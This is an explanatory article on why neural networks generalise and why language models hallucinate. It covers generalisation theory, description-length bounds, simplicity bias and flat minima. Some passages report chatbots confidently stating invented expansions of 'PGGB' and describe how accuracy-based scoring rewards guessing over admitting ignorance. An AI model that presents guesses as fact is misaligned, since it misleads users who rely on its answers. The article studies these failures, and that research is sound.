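# Why neural networks generalise well in some settings and hallucinate in others

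## The puzzle and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Its designers fix a general structure containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers until the program performs well on a set of examples, called the training data. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that produce text. They are useful because they generalise, meaning they perform correctly on cases that were not in the training data. They also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible, confidently stated falsehoods. Researchers have no agreed theory that predicts which of the two will happen for a given question.

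Language models can write text that is not in their training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, studied the language model Pythia-12B and searched all 334 billion tokens of its public training data for strings that it generated (a token is a word or a piece of one). They found no match for 93% of its ten-token strings and 99% of its 100-token strings. For text that people wrote after the data's cut-off date, the figures were 98% and 100%, so the model copies somewhat more than people do. Many of the copied strings are software licences and boilerplate code. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, had already found that older models produce new sentence structures and words. In Transformer-XL's output, 74% of sentences had an overall syntactic structure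 that no training sentence has. GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness".

On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and they reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. The Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership organisation for film and television production, uses the initials on its website, and *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) uses them for the PanGenome Graph Builder, a piece of genomics software.

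The same sentence can contain both successful generalisation and hallucination. In those answers, the spelling and grammar are correct, and two of the three expansions even fit the letters (Claude's does not).

### Training, from weights to chatbots

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights. An input, such as an image or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. It passes through layers of multiplications and additions that use the weights, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and comes out as another list of numbers that represents the answer. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Training therefore needs a loss: a single number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step in the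 direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Training repeats this update on one batch of examples after another. Programmers never enter rules of grammar or facts about geography.

Training error is the average loss, or the share of mistakes, on the examples used in training, and test error is the same quantity on examples not used in training. A network could in principle reach zero training error by storing every example, so only test error is evidence of generalisation. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tracks both losses in a model that learns to fill in masked words. At first the loss fell on both the training text and 19,531 held-out sentences. The two losses diverged when the model started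 to reproduce training text exactly or almost exactly. With more training data, this happened later, in proportion to the amount of data.

The training distribution is the source of a model's training examples, including how often each kind of example occurs. Web text, for instance, mentions the capital of France constantly and the treasurer of a village cricket club perhaps once. The training data are a finite sample from this distribution. McCoy and colleagues describe the aim as getting a model to learn the distribution and not just memorise the sample.

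For a language model the first stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of text. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and these multiply into a probability for a whole text:

$$p(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a training text reads "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 90%, the loss at that token is about 0.1. If it gave "Paris" 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The loss depends only on which token came next. The model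 writes by drawing a token from its own probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Developers tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to scores for whole answers. These stages turn a text predictor into an assistant, and developers often use them to reduce hallucination. The chatbots in the PGGB test had gone through both pretraining and post-training.

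### Two senses of generalisation

Researchers usually measure test error on held-out examples from the training distribution. Generalisation in this sense means handling new cases of a familiar kind. In a more demanding sense, it means handling cases from a different distribution. For example, a network trained to add three-digit numbers could add new pairs of three-digit numbers perfectly and still fail completely on eight-digit numbers.

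With language models, it is harder to tell which inputs lie inside the training distribution, because that distribution is enormous and, for most commercial models, secret. Any large collection of text contains many questions like "What does PGGB stand for?", but this particular abbreviation is rare. Whether the question lies inside the training distribution therefore depends on how specifically one describes it.

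### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident whenever it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so they can judge confidence from the wording without taking a view on what happens inside the network.

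This definition excludes many mistakes. A spelling mistake does not give anyone a false belief about the world. A wrong answer with an honest hedge is also an ordinary error, at least under the labelling rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, because the model has not presented the claim as fact. Those rules still count a false claim as a hallucination if the only hedge is a phrase like "many people believe". The boundary between ordinary errors and hallucinations is not sharp. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got "2" or "3" in ten trials. This looks like miscounting, but it is also a confidently stated falsehood, and they class it as a hallucination.

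Lying differs from hallucinating because a liar asserts what he does not believe. Evans and colleagues drew this distinction for language models in 2021, in a taxonomy that *HACK* (2025) describes as the closest to its own. An answer is dishonest if it departs from the model's internal "beliefs", and non-truthful if it is factually wrong, whatever those beliefs are. A hallucination is non-truthful by definition. Whether it can also be dishonest depends on whether a network has anything that counts as a belief, which the definition leaves open.

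A model can also contradict a document it has been given, which is close to the original meaning of "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it referred to translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for claims that the source does not support, and it later came to include false claims about the world. In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary has revenue exceeding them. Comparing the summary with the article is enough to reveal the error. In another example, the model has no document to contradict, but it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won.

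The two standards can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model that replies, when asked where Holmes lives, that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world, but a summarisation researcher might call it a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. The puzzle about PGGB concerns false claims about the world, and faithfulness to a supplied document is a partly separate skill.

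Some authors prefer the word "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without any intent to deceive, but they disagree about which errors it covers. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that survive every rephrasing of the question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses it for random inventions, as opposed to falsehoods that a model keeps repeating because its training data contain myths or outdated claims. A myth that a model repeats under every phrasing is therefore a confabulation under the first definition but not the second.

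### Abstention and calibration

A model that lacks an answer can abstain by outputting "I don't know" or asking for more context. Its response to a factual question can therefore be right, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy is the share of right answers, so it does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI reports all three rates for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy, which matters for the view that scoring rewards guessing.

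A hallucination rate means little without its denominator. In the same figures, the newer model's rate is 26% of all questions, against 75% for o4-mini. Counting only the questions each model attempted, the rates are 54% (26 out of 48) and 76%. The newer model still does better, but most of the improvement comes from declining to answer.

Calibration means that confidence matches how often one is right. The standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose a model makes 100 claims at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. It is calibrated if about 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are true. If only 70 of the first hundred are true, it is overconfident.

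A forecaster or a model can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet. A calibrated language model can also hallucinate, because the wording of its answer can sound more confident than its token probabilities justify. If a model gives a 10% probability to each of ten expansions of an abbreviation, and one of them is right, its probabilities are calibrated. But when it writes an answer it draws one expansion, and may state it with no sign that its probability was only 10%. Nine times out of ten, that answer is false. To avoid this, the model would have to hedge or abstain when the probability is low.

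### Why novelty does not separate success from failure

The novelty of a language model's output does not determine whether it is correct. Nearly every long string that Pythia-12B generated was new, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them were mistaken, so models probably do not go wrong whenever they go beyond their training data. Novelty is not enough to show that a model has generalised well, either. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) treats novelty as a key indicator of a model's ability to generalise, but notes that a nonsensical output is trivially novel. For mathematics problems and factual questions, the paper therefore measures novelty only among correct answers. This is sensible, but it requires a separate judgement of which answers are correct.

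McCoy and colleagues met the same difficulty in a different way. Developers can adjust how often a model chooses less likely words, and every such change that made the text more novel also made it worse, by an admittedly rough measure of quality. They also read GPT-2's novel text closely and found that it was usually well formed but fairly often had faults of meaning, such as self-contradiction. The model therefore went beyond its training data more successfully in grammar than in meaning.

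Novelty is also hard to measure. A search for exact matches can count a paraphrase of a training sentence as new because the two share no long string. Davydov and colleagues compared meanings instead of strings in a family of small models called SmolLM, and found reuse of training data over much longer passages than earlier string searches had suggested. The figures of 93% and 99% for Pythia are therefore best read as upper limits on how much of the content was new.

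The preprint by Kalai and colleagues describes two imaginary models that never err. One always outputs "I don't know", and the other recites random documents from a training set that contains no errors. Neither model hallucinates or generalises. If a training set contains only truths, any falsehood a model produces must be absent from it, so every hallucination goes beyond the data. Real training sets do contain falsehoods, and some hallucinations are just copies of them, but copying is an unlikely explanation of PGGB, where three systems gave three unrelated answers. A correct new sentence and an invented expansion both go beyond the training data, so something else must explain why one succeeds and the other fails.

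There are several possible explanations. Networks may generalise because they favour simple functions among the many that fit their training examples, and simple functions tend to hold for new cases too. They may fail because a question takes them outside the training distribution, where the examples no longer constrain the answer. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from any pattern, and Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the errors of pretrained models. A network's memory is also finite, so it may lack room for some of the facts in its training data. The same way of associating facts may produce sound inferences in some cases and false ones in others. A model may fail to use a relevant fact it has stored, or fail to assess whether it has stored that fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports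 many cases in which models chose wrongly despite having answered the relevant factual questions correctly in isolation. Finally, training and testing may reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Several of these views could be true together, but their proponents disagree about whether the preference for simple functions comes from the training procedure or from the network itself. They also disagree about whether image generators invent things and make mistakes for the same reason language models do, whether a model that generalises must also hallucinate, and whether newer models hallucinate less.

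## The view that networks generalise because they favour simple functions

A trained network computes a function, because its weights fix one output for every possible input. Many functions fit any finite set of examples but differ on other inputs, so a theory of generalisation has to explain why training tends to find one that works well on new data. The classical answer, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out around 1970, is based on the flexibility of the whole class of functions a model can represent. If the class is inflexible and the sample is large, every function in it has about the same error on the training data as on new data, so low training error is good evidence that the model will do well on new data. Low training error provides no such evidence when the class is flexible enough to fit any data. Statisticians therefore expected a model with zero training error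 to have overfitted, meaning that it had learned the noise in its examples along with the pattern.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this answer on image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and gave every training picture a random label. One frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship, so the labels no longer had any connection to the pictures. They trained standard networks on this data with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The results below come from runs without weight decay or random cropping, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

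| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain three-layer network | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. On random labels, they memorised the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. On ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Training on random labels took only a small factor longer than training on true ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones. The networks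 had evidently learned the pattern that remained in the labels and memorised the exceptions.

The architecture, the number of weights and the training procedure are the same with true and random labels, so the network can learn the same class of functions in both cases. A theory that considers only this class must therefore predict the same result for both, yet the Inception network's test accuracy differs by 76 percentage points. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, is close to its maximum for these networks, so the bound based on it gives no useful guarantee. The methods used against overfitting do not explain the difference either. With both methods in use, the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels was 89.05%, only about three points higher than without them.

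All of this is consistent with the classical theorems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the theorems guarantee good generalisation when the function class is inflexible, but imply nothing about any particular case when it is flexible. The experiment shows that the theorems do not explain why these networks generalise well.

### Flexible models with a soft preference

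Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such enormous models are simple. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that suitable measures have existed for decades and that the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. His argument relies on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. A hard bias rules some functions out, while a soft bias keeps them all available but ranks them, so that the learner uses a complicated function only when simpler ones don't fit the data.

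His running example is a polynomial, $f(x) = w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots$, with powers up to 150. Training minimises

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

so a coefficient costs more the higher its power. If the data points lie on a straight line, countless polynomials of this size pass through all of them, but the line is cheapest because every coefficient beyond $w_1$ is zero. Data with more structure draw in higher powers. Pure noise draws in a great many, and the polynomial fits that perfectly as well. It can therefore memorise noise and still generalise from structured data, just like the networks in the random-label experiment. Wilson also reports a version of the partly randomised CIFAR-10 test with a Gaussian process, an older statistical model that favours smooth functions. It fitted every altered label and still classified new pictures reasonably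 well.

The analogy is imperfect because Wilson wrote the penalty into his polynomial, whereas any preference for simplicity in a neural network is implicit. As evidence that this preference exists and grows with model size, Wilson cites a 2024 finding by Goldblum and colleagues that larger language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions. There is a separate dispute about whether the preference comes from gradient descent, the abundance of flat regions in the loss or the architecture.

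### A guarantee from description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code, and it gives "simple" an exact meaning. Choose, before seeing any data, a prefix-free code for functions, in which no code word is the beginning of another. Let $K$ be the length of the learned function's code word, and let $n$ be the number of training examples, drawn independently from the training distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

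$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, by which the true error of a single function fixed in advance exceeds its training error by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But training picks the function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all functions at once. The proof therefore divides the permitted probability of failure, $\delta$, unequally among the functions, giving $2^{-K}\delta$ to a function with a $K$-bit code word. These shares add up to at most $\delta$ because the code is prefix-free. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = 2^{-K}\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root above. The number of weights and the flexibility of the class do not appear in the bound.

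For example, suppose a network fits a million training examples in a task with two labels, and the function it learns has a 20,000-bit description. With $\delta = 0.05$, $K \ln 2$ is about 13,863, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, and the square root is 0.083. With 95% confidence, the function is therefore wrong on at most about 8% of new cases. If the labels are random instead, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways to label the examples. No code can give short descriptions to more than a tiny fraction of these, so a function that reproduces a typical random labelling needs about a million bits. The square root is then 0.59, which guarantees nothing because a coin toss is wrong only half the time. A bound based only on the class of functions the network can represent would be the same in both cases.

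Nobody can compute the length of a real network's shortest description, but any compressed file from which the network can be rebuilt gives an upper limit on it. The Inception network's 1.65 million weights take about 53 million bits at 32 bits each, and with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures the formula gives a gap of about 19. The error cannot exceed 1, so the formula is useful only if the weights are compressed. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with millions of weights far enough to guarantee, with at least 95% probability, an error of no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

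### Bounds for language models

The simple formula assumes that examples are independent and that the loss has a maximum. Neither holds for language models, because the tokens in a text depend on one another and the loss $-\log p$ is unbounded. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2023) counts whole documents as examples and caps the loss by mixing the model's probabilities with a small uniform share for every token. This produced the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. But such models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so they had to be severely compressed. The paper's method, SubLoRA, trains only a short list of numbers, which a fixed projection expands into changes to all the weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the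 required compression at more than a hundredfold and notes that it severely degrades the model, so the guarantee, though valid, covers a model that few people would want to use.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), from the same line of work, made each token an example, using an inequality that allows every token to depend on the ones before it. This raises $n$ enormously. Finzi and colleagues then sharpened the inequality and applied it to the Pythia models, at checkpoints with roughly 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computation. They compressed each model by rounding its weights to a few bits. Their bound has the form

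$$\text{true loss} \le \text{training loss} + C \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{cost of rounding}$$

where $C$ is essentially the description length per training token, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In what they present as a typical case, with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, $C$ is about 1/9. The four added terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 in total.

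The training loss in that case is about 2, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing at random among about 7 equally likely tokens, a loss of 3.8 among about 45, and random guessing among all 50,000. The bound therefore rules out mere memorisation, but it allows for much worse performance on new text than the model actually achieves. When Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on trained checkpoints, at four bits per weight, it improved with model size in step with the measured loss. They had to leave out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because the rounding failed.

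Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, made descriptions much shorter by recording how to rebuild a model instead of listing its weights. A "student" model generates numbered batches of text from its own probabilities, using a random-number generator that anyone can rerun. A "teacher" trained on real text determines which batch the student trains on next, and the description is only the list of chosen batch numbers. If the two models' probabilities are close, each number takes few bits. For models trained at the 20-to-1 ratio, the description comes to about one bit per weight. This gives tighter bounds for billion-weight models than four-bit rounding could give even if rounding lost no accuracy.

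Qiu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at the same loss. The description became shorter as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. This is strong evidence for the simplicity view, since on the classical picture more weights should mean a more complicated function. The researchers caution that the description is of the student, which closely imitates a normally trained model, and that part of the larger models' advantage comes from the extra computation used to rebuild them.

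All the token-level bounds apply only to predicting the next token after contexts like those in the training text, with each context held fixed. They therefore do not cover text that a model generates by continuing from its own earlier output. Finzi and colleagues also state that their argument shows that the models have short descriptions but does not explain why.

### Double descent

The simplicity view also accounts for double descent, a test-error curve that puzzled people for some time. As models trained on the same noisy data get larger, their test error first falls, because they become able to represent the pattern, and then rises as they begin to fit the noise. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again, sometimes below its first minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous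 in 2019, although Wilson traces it back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

At the threshold, essentially only one function fits all the examples, so a preference for simpler fits makes no difference, and that function must swing wildly to pass through every noisy point. A larger model can fit the examples perfectly in many ways. It can also represent every function that the smaller one can, so its simplest perfect fit is at least as simple. Suppose, for example, that a linear model fits one example only if its weights add up to 1. If it has one weight, that weight must be 1, but if it has four, each can be ¼, which reduces the sum of their squares from 1 to ¼. Gradient descent started from zero finds exactly this solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares.

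Wilson follows the change with a quantity called effective dimensionality,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss along one direction in the space of weights and $\alpha$ is a constant. A direction that the data pin down firmly contributes nearly 1 and a slack direction nearly 0, so the sum counts roughly how many combinations of weights the data determine. In both an image network and a linear model, it rose up to the threshold and then fell along with test error. By this count the largest models were the simpler ones. Not everyone accepts that the second descent is always real. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of the non-neural methods in Belkin's study the curve folds back into the classical U shape once one measures flexibility properly, but their criticism does not extend to deep networks.

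### Whether short descriptions explain anything

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simplicity" means something different in the new accounts than in the old theory. The old theorems concern how flexible a class of functions is, and they hold whatever the world is like. The new accounts call an individual function simple, but that depends on the language used to describe it, since a function that is short in one code can be long in another. Even the number of parameters is a poor guide, because the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter but form a class that is infinitely flexible by the classical measure. In their view, no theorem links the simplicity of a single function to generalisation in the way the old theorems did for classes, and using the phrase "Occam's razor" obscures this.

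Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the description-length bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short code words in a code chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the data. They seem to be right, because one could choose a code that gives a particular random labelling a one-bit name, and the bound would still be valid but useless for photographs. Ordinary compression does better because photographs and text are full of regularities. Wilson in effect accepts this when he cites evidence that both real-world data and neural networks tend towards short descriptions. The view therefore makes one claim about networks and another about the world, and mathematics alone cannot establish the second.

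The objection is less serious for the guarantees themselves. If a network has been compressed with a code fixed in advance, the bound holds for that network, whatever the reason its description is short. A function with a long description may also generalise well, but the bound gives no information about whether it does.

### When simplicity misleads

The simplest function that fits the training data may rely on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. In a well-known example, a classifier has to separate water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in the training pictures appear against water. Detecting water in the background is easier than recognising beaks and feet, and it works well on pictures like these, but it fails when a water bird is photographed on land.

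Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a learner will take the shortcut. They treat it as an ideal compressor, which picks the function with the lowest total cost:

$$K + N \cdot D$$

Here $K$ is again the function's description length, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is the average number of bits per label that the function wastes through imperfect prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per picture, while a rule based on the bird itself takes 10,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The bird rule is 9,000 bits longer but wastes 0.2 fewer bits per picture, so the learner uses the background shortcut with fewer than 45,000 pictures and switches to the bird rule beyond that.

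More data does not always help. If each source of pictures carries its own intricate signature, a complicated function that uses the signatures may predict the training labels best, and with enough examples its better predictions outweigh its added complexity. It then fails on pictures from a new source. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5, with colour as the easy shortcut and a bank of random watermarks as the intricate signature. They report that the networks moved between features in the order that the theory predicts for an ideal compressor. The benchmark is artificial, and real training only approximates ideal compression. Still, a preference for simplicity should produce shortcuts, so the shortcuts raised in the objection are evidence that networks have this preference and that it can do harm.

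Some tasks need a weaker preference for simple functions even when no shortcut is involved. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, altered this preference by redesigning the non-linear step between a network's layers. The usual step, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and earlier work had linked it to simple functions. They used a search procedure to design a new step for each dataset, keeping whatever improved accuracy on held-out examples. For image classification, the search improved accuracy very little and, when it started from ReLU, ended at a similar function that engineers already use.

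The results were different on 16 datasets of tabular data, which mix categories, dates and quantities. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that uses a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The redesigned step closed the gap by letting the networks learn more complex functions. This makes sense because a small change in a table, such as Saturday to Sunday, can change the answer abruptly, whereas similar pictures usually have the same label.

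Wilson can reply that enough data will override a soft preference. He also argues that a single general preference for short descriptions suits many kinds of data, including tables. But a network whose preference suits tables well enough to yield a valid guarantee can still perform worse than decision trees on the amount of data people have. The best strength for this preference seems to depend on the task. Teney and colleagues worked mostly with small networks, so their results don't show how strong it should be for a language model.

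### What an average leaves out

Even a tight bound limits only the average error over the training distribution. In the worked example, the bound guaranteed an error of at most about 8%, and a function could satisfy that while being wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of cases. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, then a researcher at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that a system that generalises well on average may fail on small groups, such as dark-skinned people in facial recognition data.

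A bound on average error reveals little about whether a model gets a single fact right. If one question in a million is about a particular stranger's birthday, getting it wrong adds 0.000001 to the error rate, far too little to detect with a margin of 0.08. The bounds for language models average over tokens, and most tokens are ordinary words that grammar and topic make fairly predictable. Such a bound could hold for a model that wrote fluent, sensible prose but got every rare date wrong.

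## Whether that preference comes from the training procedure or from the network

A preference for simple functions could come from gradient descent, which may steer the weights away from complicated functions that fit the training data just as well. It could also come from the network itself, if most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions. In that case, the training method should hardly affect how well the network generalises. Researchers can compare the two explanations, at least in small networks, by fitting the same network to the same data without gradient descent.

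### Implicit bias in the simplest case

A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), uses "implicit bias" for a preference that gradient-based training introduces although nobody wrote it into the loss. In a linear model, as in the double-descent example, gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squares, and a case with two weights shows why. Suppose the model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The sums of their squares are 25, 10 and 5. With the loss $L = \tfrac12(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$, the slope is

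$$\nabla L = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2)$$

The first bracket is a single number, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Training that starts at (0, 0) can reach only multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2) itself. This is also the fit with the smallest sum of squares. The same argument holds for more examples. Each step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and any other fit differs from the one gradient descent finds by a vector at right angles to all those inputs. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding this vector increases the sum of squares.

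The result depends on the starting point. From (3, −1), the same procedure ends at (3.8, 0.6), where the sum of squares is 14.8, because no step changes the part of the starting point at right angles to (1, 2). Real networks start from random weights, so the function they learn might also depend partly on those weights.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the random starting weights in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, and varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With small steps and batches of 128 pictures, a nine-layer network fitted more than 99.5% of its training pictures at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6%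 at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

The same network can thus fit the same pictures and generalise well or badly depending on how training begins. But Das and colleagues chose settings that would expose this effect. Adam, AdamW and Muon, three popular alternatives to plain SGD, reduced the spread to between 4 and 5 percentage points. Well-tuned SGD, with larger steps and weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step), removed the spread and reached 94.2% test accuracy. Das and colleagues think the bias that matters in practice is the network's own preference as modified by the whole training recipe.

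This bias can be derived on paper for the linear example, but not for real networks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it in real networks. The method treats the final weights as if they minimised the loss plus a hidden penalty, and works out the penalty from the slope of the loss at those weights. Suppose a model has one weight and the loss $\tfrac12(w-5)^2$, and training stops early at $w = 4$. The slope of the loss there is −1. A penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ has slope $4\lambda$, which cancels it if $\lambda = 0.25$, so stopping early had the same effect as a penalty of that strength. The method recovers the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. However, a penalty that matches the slopes well may not reproduce the original model, so the paper suggests retraining with the estimated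 penalty as a check.

### Flat minima

Many researchers explain the bias of SGD by the shape of the loss around the final weights. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. In the 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima generalise better. One reason is that the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded without raising the loss much, which shortens the network's description. SGD may tend to find flat minima because its random batches add noise to every step, which can push the weights out of a sharp minimum more easily than out of a flat one.

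Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, tested this by varying the batch size, since smaller batches are noisier. All the SGD runs fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. Test accuracy was 85.52% with batches of 32 and fell to 83.27% with batches of 2,048. In a separate comparison, the steepest curvature of the loss was 0.19 after training with batches of 32 and 2.24 with batches of 1,024. Adding the same small random noise to the weights raised the training loss by 158% in the small-batch network and by 1,932% in the large-batch network. The differences in accuracy are consistent but small, and noise may not be their only cause, because the step size changed along with the batch size.

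Johannsen also ran a control without batch noise, in which each step used all the training examples, and it reached only 32.71% test accuracy. He takes this as support for the critical role of noise, but the control is too weak for that conclusion. It used 5,000 pictures instead of 50,000 and reached only 36.7% accuracy on those. Because it failed to fit its training data, its test accuracy is little evidence of how well a noiseless fit would generalise. Over the 80 passes Johannsen gives for these experiments, a full-batch run takes 80 steps, while a run with batches of 32 takes about 125,000. Geiping and colleagues found in 2022 that gradient descent without random batches can match SGD with an added explicit penalty, so noise does not seem to be essential.

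### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2017. In a network with ReLU steps, which replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 changes the curvature of the loss but not the outputs. For example, the network $a \cdot \max(0, bx)$, trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, has loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ for positive $b$. Any positive pair with $ab = 1$ fits the example, and the steepest curvature there is $a^2 + b^2$. This is 2 when both weights are 1, but 100.01 when $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, although the two networks compute the same function. Sharpness measured this way therefore cannot by itself determine how well a function generalises.

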